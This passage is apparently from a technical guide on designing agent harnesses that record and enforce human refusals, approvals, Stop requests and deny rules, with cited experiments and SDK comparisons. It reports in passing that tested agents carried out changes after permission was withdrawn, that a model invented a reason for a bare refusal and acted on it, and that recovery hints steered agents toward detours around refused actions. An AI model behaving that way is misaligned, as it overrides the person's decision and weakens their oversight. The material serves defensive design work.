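pending  --> expired     a time limit passes

approved --> refused     a newer refusal covers the action   }
approved --> withdrawn   someone presses Stop                } only before
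approved --> expired     the approval runs out               } the action starts
```

The refused, withdrawn and expired states are final. If the programmer changes their mind about request 118, they lift the refusal, and the model has to make a new request with a new id. Reviving the old request would be risky because the situation may have changed. For example, a forced push that was harmless when the model requested it could destroy work that a colleague has pushed to the branch since.

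An approval should depend on the circumstances in which the person gave it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a manager who approves payment of an invoice before the company blocks the vendor. The paper's design ties each approval to the current state of the task, so blocking the vendor cancels the approval. The harness can also use each approval only once.

A withdrawn request can still be visible on another screen. Suppose the programmer presses Stop on a laptop while the prompt for the forced push is also showing on their phone, then taps "Allow" on the phone out of habit. That approval must fail, so the harness has to check that the request is still pending and mark it approved in a single step that nothing can interrupt. If these are separate steps, a Stop can arrive between them, and the command will still run.

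*HGC* (2026) separates the decision to allow an action from the moment the program sends it. Just before sending, the program checks again that the approval still holds and marks it as used. *Agenra* (2026) also uses up an approval before it runs the tool. If the program crashes between these two steps, the person may have to approve the action again, but the action can't run twice on one approval.

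The final check also catches refusals that arrive late. In *Faramesh* (2026), a person's approval only updates the stored state, and the action goes through the ordinary check again before it runs. *Right to History* (2026) also resubmits an approved action, because permissions may have changed while the action was waiting.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents without that last check by withdrawing permission immediately before their first change. In all twelve runs with four of the models, the agent made the change anyway. The benchmark's scoring program gave these runs full marks, so a team that looked only at task scores would not have noticed the violations. When the harness checked permission again at execution, it blocked every change for which permission had been withdrawn. As in Leong's test, this result follows from how the check works.

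If the person says "No" after the action has started, the harness should stop the running command and block any further calls.

*Right to History* counts a timeout as a rejection. The action does not run in either case, but the record should distinguish the two. After a timeout, the harness may reasonably ask again when the person returns, because nobody has answered. Asking again after a refusal would teach the person that refusing has little effect.

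### Older approvals and where to store them

Monday's approval of all pushes is still in the settings when the programmer refuses the forced push on Thursday. The newer refusal must override that approval, and it will if the check always reads deny rules first. The harness then does not have to compare dates. One of the faults Joshi says a builder should test for is an old "always allow" that overrides a newer deny rule.

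The fault can occur when a harness looks up saved approvals first to avoid running the whole check, because it then never reaches the new deny rule. A harness that stores earlier decisions can have the same problem. *AgentBouncer*, for instance, stores its model's decisions for the rest of a run and can extend a decision about one file to everything in its parent folder. A harness with such a store has to clear every stored approval that a new refusal covers.

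The harness should keep a refusal in force even when a later approval covers the same action, and offer to lift the refusal as a separate step. A person who approves all pushes on Friday may have forgotten refusing forced pushes on Thursday. If the approval overrode the refusal, a quick click on "don't ask again" might cancel a decision the person had made with care.

**Agent software has to store standing approvals where the model cannot write.** Refusals need this protection too, because deleting a deny rule has the same effect as adding permission. Joshi's harness keeps saved approvals in a file that neither its file tools nor its sandboxed shell can change. In tests, every attempt to write to the file by either route failed in every permission mode. The harness also shows the person what an approval will cover before saving it.

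A project that someone else wrote can also contain rules. Claude Code applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, because they can only restrict the agent, but it ignores allow rules, such as one permitting the agent to push, until the person says they trust the folder.

### Choosing the scope of the refusal

The programmer clicked "No" on one command. They may have objected only to that command, to forced pushes in general, or to any change to the shared repository. The software will make different mistakes depending on which interpretation it enforces.

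| What the refusal covers | What it wrongly permits | What it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The exact command | A forced push to another shared branch, or the same push with a small difference in the text | The same command later, when the team may want it |
| All forced pushes to the repository | An ordinary push of unfinished work, if the programmer wanted that stopped too | A forced push to a branch that only the agent uses |
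| All changes to the remote | Nothing on the remote, provided the agent has read-only access | Ordinary pushes, so colleagues cannot review finished work |

Exact matching suits approvals better than refusals. Joshi's harness lets a command run outside the sandbox under a standing approval only if it matches the approved text byte for byte, so one extra space brings up a new prompt, which takes the person a few seconds to answer. But when a refusal fails to match, the remaining rules decide whether the action runs. In the example, the project's ask rule would prompt the person before a forced push to another branch, but in a project without such a rule, Monday's approval would let the push run.

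A refusal of all changes to the remote is the easiest to enforce fully, because the programmer can remove the agent's write access. Anthropic's documentation has an example configuration that blocks commands beginning with `git push`, but because it matches the command's text, it does not cover every way of changing the remote. Refusing all changes makes sense if the programmer is worried about unreviewed work reaching colleagues. If they only want to protect the branch's history, refusing all changes also stops the agent from delivering any work, which gives them a reason to turn the rule off.

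Refusing all forced pushes fits the danger in the example most closely, because a forced push can destroy colleagues' work. The lecturer's settings in the UT Austin slides include such a rule, one of about twenty guardrails against accidents. Here the harness would store the deny rule, and an administrator would configure the server to reject forced pushes to shared branches. If the agent regularly needs to force-push to its own branch, the deny rule has to name the shared branches, because an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule.

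The harness cannot determine the intended scope of a refusal from a click, and it should not rely on the model to guess. Until the person chooses a wider scope, the safe assumption is that they have refused only this call and approved nothing else. Before saving a wider rule, the harness should show the person exactly what it would cover.

### What Stop has to do

Stop ends all work in progress, and its use is not reserved for rare emergencies. In logs of one person's use of a harness, Joshi counted 40 turns that the person had stopped and 320 that had completed.

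After someone presses Stop, the harness must not start another tool or send another request to the model. The stop signal has to skip ahead of any queued messages, and the harness has to check for it before every tool and every request, including automatic retries. If the harness checks only once per round of the agent loop, a tool can still start between checks.

Commands that are already running have to end as well, together with any other programs they have started. A harness can easily appear to stop a command without actually stopping it. Joshi interrupted the author's own harness four seconds into a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end. The person would have believed that the action had been prevented. A harness should report a command as stopped only after the operating system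 confirms that its processes have ended.

The harness withdraws open permission prompts, so a later tap on "Allow" has no effect. It also stops helper agents and the commands they started. Joshi would let background work from earlier turns continue, such as a test server the person started an hour ago. That is convenient, but people will reasonably assume that Stop ends everything, so the harness should list whatever is still running and offer to end it.

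Stopping a run cannot recall anything that has already left the computer. If the server has accepted the forced push, ending the local Git process will not restore the old history. *Stop Means Stop* requires the gate to release every operation with an outside effect before it runs, and each release applies to one identified operation in one run. The harness can then stop a run by refusing all further releases, even if some of the run's processes are slow to end, but it cannot control operations that the gate has already released.

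Pressing Stop halts the agent but does not refuse any particular action. If the programmer later types "continue", the model may call for the forced push again, and the harness should treat that call as a new request. A person who wants to prevent an action from ever running also has to record a refusal.

### Compaction, restarts and helper agents

Compaction changes only the conversation. The permission check reads the refusal record directly, so it blocks the forced push even if the summary omits the refusal. Telling the model about the refusal still helps, because otherwise the model may plan its work around a command that cannot run. After each compaction, Joshi's harness reloads the standing rules into the context from their original files. A harness can do the same with a list of active refusals, which will be accurate even if the summary is poor.

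For a refusal to survive a restart, the harness has to write it to disk before closing the prompt. Joshi's harness passes each log entry to the operating system immediately, which protects the entry if the harness crashes but not if the power fails. Forcing the entry onto the storage device protects against both but takes longer. People refuse actions rarely enough that the delay hardly matters. When the harness restarts, it has to load the refusals before it accepts any tool call.

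Prompts still awaiting an answer when the software restarts are harder to handle. *Agent-First Tool API* saves them so that work can resume when the answer comes. Joshi does not settle whether they should survive a restart, and describes a fault in which the program answered an open prompt with "cancel" as it closed, and the harness later treated this as the person's refusal. The simpler choice is to mark such prompts as withdrawn and let the model ask again. A restart also must not resume work that the person had stopped.

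If a crash leaves it unclear whether an approved action ran, the harness should record the outcome as unknown and have the agent check before trying again. For a forced push, the agent should check the branch on the server.

The refusal also has to cover calls made by helper agents. Silverlock's restrictions apply to the whole task, including work the agent delegates. When a restriction takes effect, the harness cancels outdated work or lets it finish, and waits for every component that enforces the rules to confirm the new state. If any component doesn't confirm, the task cannot proceed.

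Approvals should not pass from one agent to another in the same way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a new approval or a new limit on scope when one agent delegates to another. The programmer who approved a push by the main agent had one piece of work in mind, and a helper may push something else.

An outside agent program that runs inside the harness may have its own tools and permission settings, so some of its calls may never reach the harness's check. To enforce the refusal on those calls, the harness has to route them through the check or confine the outside program with a sandbox and limited credentials.

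A helper that is already running when the person refuses may still act on old permissions. For example, a helper may start at two o'clock with a copy of the permissions then in force, and the programmer may refuse forced pushes at five past. *HGC* says the program must block such outdated helpers when they try to send a request. Stopping them from updating the database afterwards is not enough, because by then the push has already reached the server.

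## Choosing what to tell the model after a refusal

On Thursday the programmer refused `git push --force origin main`, and the harness did not run it. Unless the harness ends the turn there, it has to send the model some text in place of the command's output, and the model replies to that text. The model may request the same push again, vary the command, carry on with other work, or stop and report to the programmer. The permission check blocks any call that matches the refusal, but it does not determine which of these the model tries.

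*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts failed tool calls by what the agent should do next. After a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call, and after an edit with an empty field, it should correct the call. The paper treats a permission denial as a failure the agent cannot repair, so the agent should stop calling the tool and tell the user. A person's refusal needs the same response, except that the agent can often finish other parts of the task first. If the harness words the refusal like an ordinary error, the model may well retry the call or try to correct it.

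### Five possible replies

| Reply | Sample text for the refused push | What the model still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | An empty tool result | Whether the command ran |
| Bare denial | "Denied." | Who refused, and whether a retry might work |
| Named refuser | "The user refused this command. It did not run." | What the user objected to |
| Reason | "The user refused this command. It did not run. The user's reason: a colleague pushed to main this morning." | Whether the refusal ends once the colleague's work is safe |
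| Structured feedback | "Status: not run. Decision: user refused. Covers: all forced pushes to this repository. Unmet condition: the user or the maintainer has to lift the refusal." | Very little, if the record is accurate |

A harness should return exactly one result for every call, so telling the model nothing after a refusal means returning an empty result. Many shell commands also print nothing when they succeed, so the model may carry on as if the action had worked.

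A bare "denied" removes that doubt but, according to Joshi, encourages retries and workarounds. Joshi recommends that every refusal message state the source of the refusal, say that the action did not happen and, for firm rules, forbid workarounds. Joshi adds that such text can discourage a model from requesting the same action in another form but can't prevent it.

The search-tool experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, described earlier, also compared wordings. When the search had found nothing reliable, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up on about half of the unanswerable questions, whether the tool returned a bare code or an empty list. An explanation raised the figure to 57%, and adding a sentence that suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown" raised it to 81%. A mild warning above the usual search results made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave up only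 about 6% of the time even with the added sentence. The experiment didn't involve a person's refusal, but it suggests that a refusal message should include the next step as well as the explanation.

### Two tests of fuller feedback

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested replies from a permission check designed to stop planted instructions. A language model describes each tool call, for instance whether its inputs match the user's request, and fixed rules then allow or deny the call. In the paper's example, Alice asks an agent to refund Bob $1,500, but a note hidden in the transaction list directs the money to Eve. After the check blocks the transfer to Eve and returns a warning that the recipient does not match the request, the agent pays Bob.

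The comparison tested three kinds of reply on 70 cases chosen as likely to produce denials, using the model MiniMax-M2.7. The first two columns of results cover only the cases in which a denial occurred.

| Reply after a denial | Agent still completed the user's task | Agent had at least two calls denied | Attack succeeded (all 70 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full structured feedback | 50.00% | 56.25% | 0% |
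| "Tool call denied" | 32.50% | 70.00% | 0% |
| Silence | 34.88% | 76.74% | 2.86% |

Over all 70 cases, the agent completed 42 tasks with full feedback, 37 with the generic message and 35 with silence. The generic message did no better than silence at helping the agent finish after a denial, and the small difference between them means little with so few cases. Even with full feedback, more than half of the agents that were denied once were denied again.

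The attack figure for silence comes from two cases. The fixed rules were the same in all three conditions, so leaving out the message did not loosen them. When Ma and colleagues audited six apparent attack successes in their main experiment, they found that the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning and that no harmful call had run. The two cases here may have the same explanation. The detailed feedback did not help the attackers, but their planted texts were fixed in advance and could not be adapted to it.

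*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model worked through 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company, while a checker enforced the company's rules. In one set of runs, the agent learned only that the denied call had not run. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

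With feedback, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, partly because the models repeated denied actions less often. The 2-billion-parameter model, for example, went from about 1.9 attempts per denied action to 1.4. Across all five models, agents later met the missing requirement and properly carried out 48 denied actions (9.1%), up from 34 (5.5%) without feedback. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02).

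Task success rose from 68.9% with bare denials to 70.9% with feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Without any checker it was 72.7%. The largest model did worse with feedback, falling from 75.9% to 71.2%, although its recoveries rose from 3 to 10. The feedback cannot explain most of that fall, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with bare denials, the run with feedback had no denials. Sankar and colleagues ran each task once per condition with some randomness in the model's output, so two runs could diverge before the checker intervened.

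The evidence is therefore stronger for fewer wasted attempts than for more finished tasks. Neither experiment separately measured the effect of telling the model who refused. Software issued the denials in both, so the results may not fully apply when a person refuses.

### Reasons and conditions

In the customer-service test, a recovery meant that the denied action eventually ran. That is the right outcome for a rule such as "get the customer's confirmation first", because the rule defines what the agent has to do before it can act. A person who refuses an action usually hasn't set a condition under which the agent may take it later.

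Suppose the programmer refuses the forced push and comments, "the tests are failing". The agent repairs the tests and requests the push again. The programmer may have wanted that, or may have had several objections and typed only the first. The harness should pass on the reason but state separately what would lift the refusal. Claude Code's auto mode similarly handles limits that a person states in conversation. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, the model's own judgment that a condition has been met does not lift them.

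If the person gave no reason, the harness should include that in its message to the model. In the March exchange, the model supplied its own explanation for a bare "no" and acted on it. The harness should not add a reason of its own either, even a plausible one.

Specific instructions work well when the agent is allowed to repair the failure. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested error messages for tools that connect to agents through MCP, a common standard. When a permission was missing and the message gave only the cause, agents ended the turn without a repair in at least 89% of trials. Recovery reached 28% with "Please re-authorize to continue" and 53% when the message named the login tool. If a login has expired, the builder should therefore name the login tool. After a person's refusal, ending the turn without a repair is often the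 desired result, so a plain statement of the cause is better. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that recovery hints can steer an agent towards another route to the refused result.

For the refused push, a complete message might read:

> The user refused `git push --force origin main` at the permission prompt and gave no reason. The command did not run. The refusal covers every forced push to this repository until Friday at 18:00, unless the user or the maintainer lifts it earlier. Do not try to replace the branch's history in any other way. Continue with work that does not depend on this push. If none remains, stop and tell the user what you could not finish.

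The harness can build the message from fixed instructions and facts in the refusal record, so no model has to write it. The harness leaves out any claim that the branch on the server is unchanged, because a colleague may have pushed to it and the harness has not checked.

**Placement matters as well as wording.** Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models and found that moving the same guidance could change a model's next action. When they replaced the failed call with a note about it, Llama models often failed to stop when they should have. Keeping the failed call and adding the note in a new user message avoided this, though it was not the best arrangement for every model. A harness should therefore leave the refused call in the context next to its result. If it repeats the refusal in a user message, it should label the text as a note from the program, as Woo and colleagues do, because the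 person did not write it.

### Continuing or ending the turn

Claude Code ends the turn when a person answers "No" without a comment. This is sensible because the person is present and the model could only guess what they want instead. If they add a comment, the model usually has enough information to continue.

In auto mode, the harness lets the model continue after the action classifier blocks an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this design "deny-and-continue". The model receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith by looking for a safer approach and not trying to get around the block. The reason given is usually just the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", which is more informative than a bare denial but less than a full explanation.

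The main argument for continuing is that the classifier makes mistakes. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, a session with 500 harmless calls would have two mistaken blocks on average. If every mistaken block ended the session, and the mistakes were independent, only about one in seven such sessions would finish. With deny-and-continue, the agent usually has to retry once after a mistaken block.

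After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the person. Auto mode resumes if the person approves the action in the prompt. The first limit catches an agent that is stuck on one obstacle. The second catches an agent that alternates between blocked and permitted calls, and so never reaches three blocks in a row. Users cannot change either limit.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, these limits don't stop an agent in a non-interactive run. The harness still blocks the denied action, but it has no prompt to show, and the run continues. Anthropic originally described the harness as ending such a run when it reached a limit. A builder who wants repeated denials to end an unattended run has to count them in the program that started it.

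Retrying a blocked call matters more when a model, rather than a fixed rule, decides whether to allow it. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so a retry only wastes effort. Ma and colleagues had a model answer each of 50 authorisation questions 20 times, allowing or denying the call each time. It gave the same answer all 20 times for only 32% of the questions. An agent that keeps requesting a blocked call may therefore get it approved by chance.

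A harness can be stricter after a person's refusal because the decision is already on record. If the model requests the same action again, the harness should block it without asking the person again, and repeat its message to the model once. If the model makes the request a third time, the message is probably not working, and the harness should end the turn and show the person why. Joshi treats the best limit on repeated requests as an open question, since a low limit can cut off useful alternatives and a high one lets the agent loop for longer.

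What to tell the model also depends on what remains of the task. If the agent still has documentation to write, it can do that without the forced push. If the push was the last step, the agent should end its turn by clearly reporting that the work has not reached the server. In an unattended run, the agent can finish whatever does not depend on the blocked action and list that action for the person to decide on later.

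### Reporting why the action did not run

The message to the model should distinguish a person's refusal from the other causes the harness records, because the sensible next step depends on the cause.

| What happened | Accurate message | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The person chose "No" | "The user refused this command. It did not run." | Leave the action alone |
| The person pressed Stop while the prompt was open | "The user stopped the turn before answering. Nobody refused this command, and it did not run." | Wait, and ask again if the person resumes the work |
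| Nobody was present | "This command needs approval, and nobody is here to give it. It did not run." | Do other work and list the command for the person |
| The classifier gave no verdict | "The safety check returned no verdict. The command did not run." | Retry a limited number of times, then report the problem |
| The person pressed Stop after the command had started | "The user stopped this command while it was running. It may have changed something." | Check what changed before doing anything else |

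Joshi describes a fault in which the harness withdraws a prompt because the person pressed Stop, then tells the model "denied, do not retry". Suppose the prompt was for an ordinary push that the programmer would have approved, but they stopped the agent to take a phone call. When they later type "continue", the agent avoids the push and may report that the programmer has forbidden it. The programmer then has to work out where this supposed refusal came from and get the agent to disregard it.

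The opposite mistake is to report a refusal as a technical fault. For temporary failures, Woo and colleagues give the model the sentence "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." That sentence would be false after a person's refusal, and it would encourage the model to request the action again. Their software has to infer the cause of a failure from labels and error text, and it adds no guidance when the cause is unclear. A harness that has just blocked a call can take the cause from its own record.

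Claude Code distinguishes some of these causes when counting. If a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request for a verdict, the harness blocks the action but does not count the block towards the limits of 3 and 20. When Anthropic's server reviews actions and gives no verdict, the harness can stop the turn after ten such responses in a row. These are faults in the checking system, not evidence that the agent is pushing against a boundary.

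Even the message "It did not run" can be false. Some harnesses save time by starting read-only calls before the model has finished its reply. Joshi warns that if something then blocks the reply, the harness may report that a file read did not run when it did. For a command interrupted by a crash, Joshi's message is "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

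## Offering answers beyond yes and no

The programmer who clicked "No" on the forced push may have wanted it to go to a different branch, to wait until a colleague had finished, or never to happen in that repository. A prompt with only two answers records the same refusal in all three cases. The programmer can explain in a comment which one they meant, but only the model reads the comment.

### Nine useful answers

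| Answer | What the harness stores and enforces | What the model only reads |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | An approval that the harness uses up when the call runs | The command's output |
| Allow for the session | A standing approval that ends with the session | The command's output |
| Always allow | A standing approval saved on disk | The command's output |
| Allow with edited arguments | An approval for the edited call only | A note about the change, then the output |
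| Refuse this call | A block on this call | A report of the refusal |
| Refuse and explain | The same block, and nothing more | The report and the person's reason |
| Refuse this kind of action from now on | A deny rule | The report and a description of what the rule covers |
| Refuse and stop | A block on this call, and the end of the turn | The report, once the person starts another turn |
| Postpone | The waiting request, a time to ask again and a temporary block | A notice that the person has not decided |

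The software does not enforce a person's explanation, even if it is worded as a general rule. The person has to choose "Refuse this kind of action from now on" to create an enforced rule, so a prompt should put that choice right next to the comment box.

Nine buttons would be too many for one prompt. A builder can show the three or four most likely answers for each tool and put the others in a menu.

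### What people say when they object

Logs of real sessions show how people object when they can type whatever they like. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users objected in about half of all turns, pushing back against the agent's work in 45.7% and interrupting it in another 4.5%.

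The 45.7% combines corrections, rejections and failure reports. Together with interruptions, they correspond to the answers above as follows:

| Objection | Typical wording | Closest answer at a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "you changed the wrong file" | Allow with edited arguments, or refuse and explain |
| Rejection | "I don't want that" | Refuse this call, or refuse this kind of action from now on |
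| Failure report | "this still doesn't work" | None, because the action has already run |
| Interruption | The person stops the agent mid-turn | Refuse and stop |

The shares are rough because a small language model labelled the pushback. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, the model chose the right category 67% of the time and correctly identified whether a prompt was pushback at all 79% of the time. Some of the pushback also doesn't reflect a mistake by the agent, because a user who changes their mind counts as making a correction.

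The pushback came after the agent had finished its turn, so a better permission prompt would have helped only where the harness showed one before the disputed action.

A user who objects to an action may need both to stop it and to forbid it in future. In a session that Baumann and colleagues reproduce, a user asked for a change to a README, the file that introduces a project, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted, which ended the turn, and repeated the request word for word. But an interruption alone doesn't create a rule against installing software. A harness could offer to save such a rule whenever someone stops a running command.

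### Editing a call before it runs

Editing is useful when only a detail of a request is wrong. In an example from LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to a widely used library for building agents, the model generates a request to write the file `orders_archive.csv`. The reviewer changes the path to `archive/orders_2024.csv`, and the file is saved there.

The model's context still contains the original call. If the harness returned only the output, the context would contain a request to write one file and a result for another, and the model might try to write the first file again. To prevent this, LangChain puts a note before the output in the mode it recommends for new agents. The note says that a human reviewer replaced the call, lists the arguments that were used, and adds, "Do not re-issue your original call." Developers can reword or remove the note.

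The library also checks that the edited arguments have the right form. If the reviewer accidentally deletes the file's contents from the call, the library rejects the edit, saves nothing and accepts a corrected answer. The Python version skips this check for some tools. Even where the check runs, it would accept a well-formed path to a folder that the person has told the agent to leave alone. A harness should run every edited call through its deny rules again, since a reviewer can mistype a path.

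Small edits work best. LangChain warns that after a large edit, the model may reconsider its approach and run the tool several times. If the request needs more than a small fix, the person should refuse it and explain what they want.

When a person edits a request before approving it, the harness can fail to record a refusal. Suppose they remove one folder from a list of deletions and approve the rest. The harness stores an approval for the shorter list but no record that the person wanted to keep that folder. The model can try to delete it a minute later, and an older standing approval might let the deletion run without a prompt. When someone removes an item, the prompt should offer a choice between refusing it and deciding later.

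### How programming interfaces carry the answers

The Claude Agent SDK is Anthropic's toolkit for building applications around Claude Code's harness. The developer supplies a function called `canUseTool`. When a tool call needs approval, the harness passes the tool's name and inputs to this function and waits. The function shows the person a prompt and returns either `allow` or `deny`, with some extra fields. Tessl, which publishes reference material for software libraries, lists these fields in its copy of the SDK's definitions.

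LangChain's library pauses the run, saves its state and waits for a decision. It used to offer three decisions, `approve`, `edit` and `reject`, and now has a fourth, `respond`.

| Answer | Claude Agent SDK | LangChain |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | `allow` | `approve` |
| Allow for the session, or always | `allow` with a rule in `updatedPermissions` | No such decision |
| Allow with edited arguments | `allow` with `updatedInput` | `edit` |
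| Refuse, with or without a reason | `deny` with a `message` | `reject`, with an optional message |
| Refuse this kind of action from now on | A separate deny rule | No such decision |
| Refuse and stop | `deny` with `interrupt` set to true | `reject`, after which the application has to end the run |
| Postpone | Leave the function waiting, or return `defer` from a hook | Leave the request unanswered |

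Before version 2.1.207, the SDK required `updatedInput` with every approval, even when the input was unchanged, and denied the call if the field was missing. Now the original input runs unless the function returns a different one.

A developer can also limit which answers a reviewer can give for each tool. In LangChain's example, the reviewer can edit a file before the agent writes it but can only approve or reject a database command.

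Three features of these interfaces can turn a refusal into something weaker:

- **LangChain's `respond` is for questions, not refusals.** It returns the person's words as the result of a successful call. If someone answers a deletion request this way with "leave it alone", the tool does not run, but the model receives the words as the output of a tool that worked. LangChain tells developers to use `reject` instead.
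- **A changing condition can override a rejection.** A developer can supply a test that decides which calls need review, and the library runs it again when the agent resumes. If the answer has changed from "review" to "no review", the tool runs even though the person rejected it. This could happen if the test counts the files in a folder and another program removes some while the person is thinking. The test should depend only on the call's own inputs.
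- **The model can write its own multiple-choice question.** In the Claude Agent SDK, such questions pass through `canUseTool` as well. A model could ask whether to delete some old files and offer "Yes", "Never" and "Later". On screen this might look just like a permission prompt, but the SDK returns the answer to the model as text. "Never" would create no rule.

### Why approvals are easier to save than refusals

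Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK can send suggested rules with a request for approval. An "always allow" button only has to return one of these rules with `allow`, and matching calls then skip the prompt. A `deny` response can include a message and an instruction to stop, but not a rule, so a lasting refusal needs a separate entry in the deny list, which developers can add through the `disallowed_tools` setting. Letta's agent toolkit has the same imbalance, accepting saved permissions with `allow` but only a message and an instruction to stop with `deny`.

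Designers may have done this because saved approvals reduce the number of prompts, whereas an unsaved refusal seems to lead only to another prompt. A good deny rule is also harder to suggest automatically, because it has to cover other forms of the same action.

Wang, Li and Tian found that "always allow" clicks and session-wide approvals keep widening what an agent may do, and that none of the 21 products they studied had a principled way to narrow it again. The person can still write deny rules, but that takes more work than clicking "always allow".

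A builder can add a "never allow" button that saves the person's refusal as a rule. The application should show the person the rule before saving it, and return `deny` only after it is saved. If it returned `deny` first and then crashed, the call would stay blocked but the rule would be lost.

The rule also belongs in the deny list or in a hook that runs before every tool call. A refusal stored in `canUseTool` can be skipped, because the harness calls that function only if no earlier step has allowed or denied the call. If the programmer approved all pushes on Monday, for example, the function never receives a push. Anthropic recommends the hook for checking calls that a rule or a permission mode has already allowed.

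### Whether to remember refusals by default

If the harness doesn't store refusals, the person has to refuse again every time the model or a helper agent repeats the request, and a single approval given out of fatigue overrides all the earlier refusals. Storing a refusal for too long is also the less harmful mistake in most cases, because people usually notice when an old refusal blocks something they want.

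Some indirect evidence suggests that past objections are worth keeping. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replayed 89 recorded coding sessions with a simulated user. They told one agent to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to, and another to repeat them. The first agent scored higher on 52 tasks and lower on 23, on a measure that rewards finished work and few messages from the user. But the test had no agent without such instructions, so it does not show how much an ordinary agent would gain. With three other designs of simulated user, the difference could have been due to chance.

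An example from the same paper shows the danger of turning a refusal into a lasting rule. A user objects because an agent has committed a change (recorded it in the project's history) too early. The user still wants the commit later, so a harness that responded to this "No" by banning commits would block it.

Remembered refusals also accumulate. A deny rule overrides every approval, so a misclick in March could block a harmless command in June. Someone who can't find the cause may switch off the whole permission check to get their work done.

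A sensible default is to remember only the exact call the person refused. For the rest of the task, the harness blocks identical requests and shows the person their earlier refusal with a button to lift it. In the commit example, the person types "now commit", sees why the harness blocked the command, and lifts the refusal with one click. After the task ends, an identical call prompts the person again, even if an old approval would cover it. A wider refusal should require an explicit choice and should remain in force after the task ends.

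### Postponing a decision

The simplest way to postpone a decision is to pause the agent. In the Claude Agent SDK, `canUseTool` can wait indefinitely, but the program has to keep running meanwhile. For longer waits, a hook can return `defer`, so the program can close and later resume from the saved session.

*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes approvals that can wait for months. Its examples include sending a reminder after 4 hours, referring the request to a manager after 24 hours, and stopping the task with an error after seven days, without running the action. Cloudflare also recommends storing open requests so they survive a lost connection.

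Pausing is a poor choice if the agent has other useful work, because one undecided question holds up all of it. The harness can instead use the call's result to tell the model that the call has not run and the decision is still open. It can keep the request in its own records while the agent continues.

The harness must also block the action until the person decides. Otherwise, a helper agent might request the same deletion, and an older approval might let it through. If no approval covers the deletion, the person would get a second prompt for a question they just put off, so the harness should attach any repeated request to the one already waiting.

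### An example with three folders

One Friday, an agent freeing up disk space requests permission to run `rm -r build recordings exports-2024`, which would delete three folders. The programmer can regenerate everything in `build`. `recordings` holds the only copies of some customer interviews. The accountants may still need `exports-2024`, and the programmer can't ask them until Monday.

Answering "Yes" would destroy the interviews. "No" would protect all three folders for now but would not free any space or keep the interviews safe from later requests. The harness should list the folders separately and let the programmer answer for each one. It then stores this:

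| Folder | Answer | What the harness enforces |
|---|---|---|
| `build` | Allow once | One run of `rm -r build` |
| `recordings` | Refuse this kind of action from now on | A deny rule against deleting, moving or emptying the folder, for every agent, until the programmer lifts it |
| `exports-2024` | Postpone | The same block until the programmer answers, and a new prompt on Monday at 09:00 |

The harness should save both blocks before it deletes `build`, so that a crash halfway through cannot leave the other two folders unprotected. A command such as `rm -r *` would delete `recordings` without naming it, so the harness should also make that folder read-only in the sandbox.

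The harness can build its message to the model from the stored answers:

> The user changed your command before it ran. The harness ran `rm -r build` without an error and did not delete `recordings` or `exports-2024`. The user refused to delete `recordings`. This refusal has no end date, and only the user can lift it. The user has not decided about `exports-2024`. The harness will ask again on Monday, so do not request the deletion before then. Do not move, empty or overwrite either folder. Look for space elsewhere in the project. If you cannot free enough, tell the user how much is still needed.

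With the Claude Agent SDK, the application would return `allow` and put `rm -r build` in `updatedInput`. The same response can carry deny rules for the other two folders in `updatedPermissions`, but the application has to store the postponed request and its Monday reminder itself.

LangChain's library works better here if the model requests each deletion in a separate call. In the library's default mode, the reviewer has to decide on all the calls together. In the mode that LangChain recommends for new agents, each call has its own identifier, so the programmer can approve one, reject another and leave a third waiting. A rejection still covers only one call, so the application has to add the lasting rule.

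If a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while the library still shows them as waiting. Answering again would run those tools twice, which is mostly harmless when deleting `build` but would repeat a payment. LangChain advises developers to check the answers before sending them or to send them one at a time.

On Monday the harness shows the prompt for `exports-2024` again, with the folder's current size and last-modified date, because somebody may have used the folder over the weekend. If the programmer approves, the harness removes the temporary block, checks the deletion against the remaining rules and runs it. It reports the outcome to the model in a new note, since the original call already has its result. If the programmer doesn't answer, the harness leaves the folder in place.

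## Deciding when to ask

The programmer could refuse the forced push because a rule in the project's settings made the harness ask first. Someone had decided in advance that the harness should ask about forced pushes but not test runs. If a harness asks too rarely, unwanted actions run before anyone has seen them, but if it asks too often, people stop reading the requests and approve unwanted actions along with the rest.

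### A cost rule

Suppose the harness is holding a tool call that no rule covers. It can run the call or show a permission prompt, and four quantities determine which is cheaper:

- *p* is the chance that the action is unacceptable to the person.
- *L* is the loss if an unacceptable action runs.
- *d* is the chance that the person catches an unacceptable action at the prompt.
- *c* is the cost of the prompt, including the person's time and the interruption to their own work.

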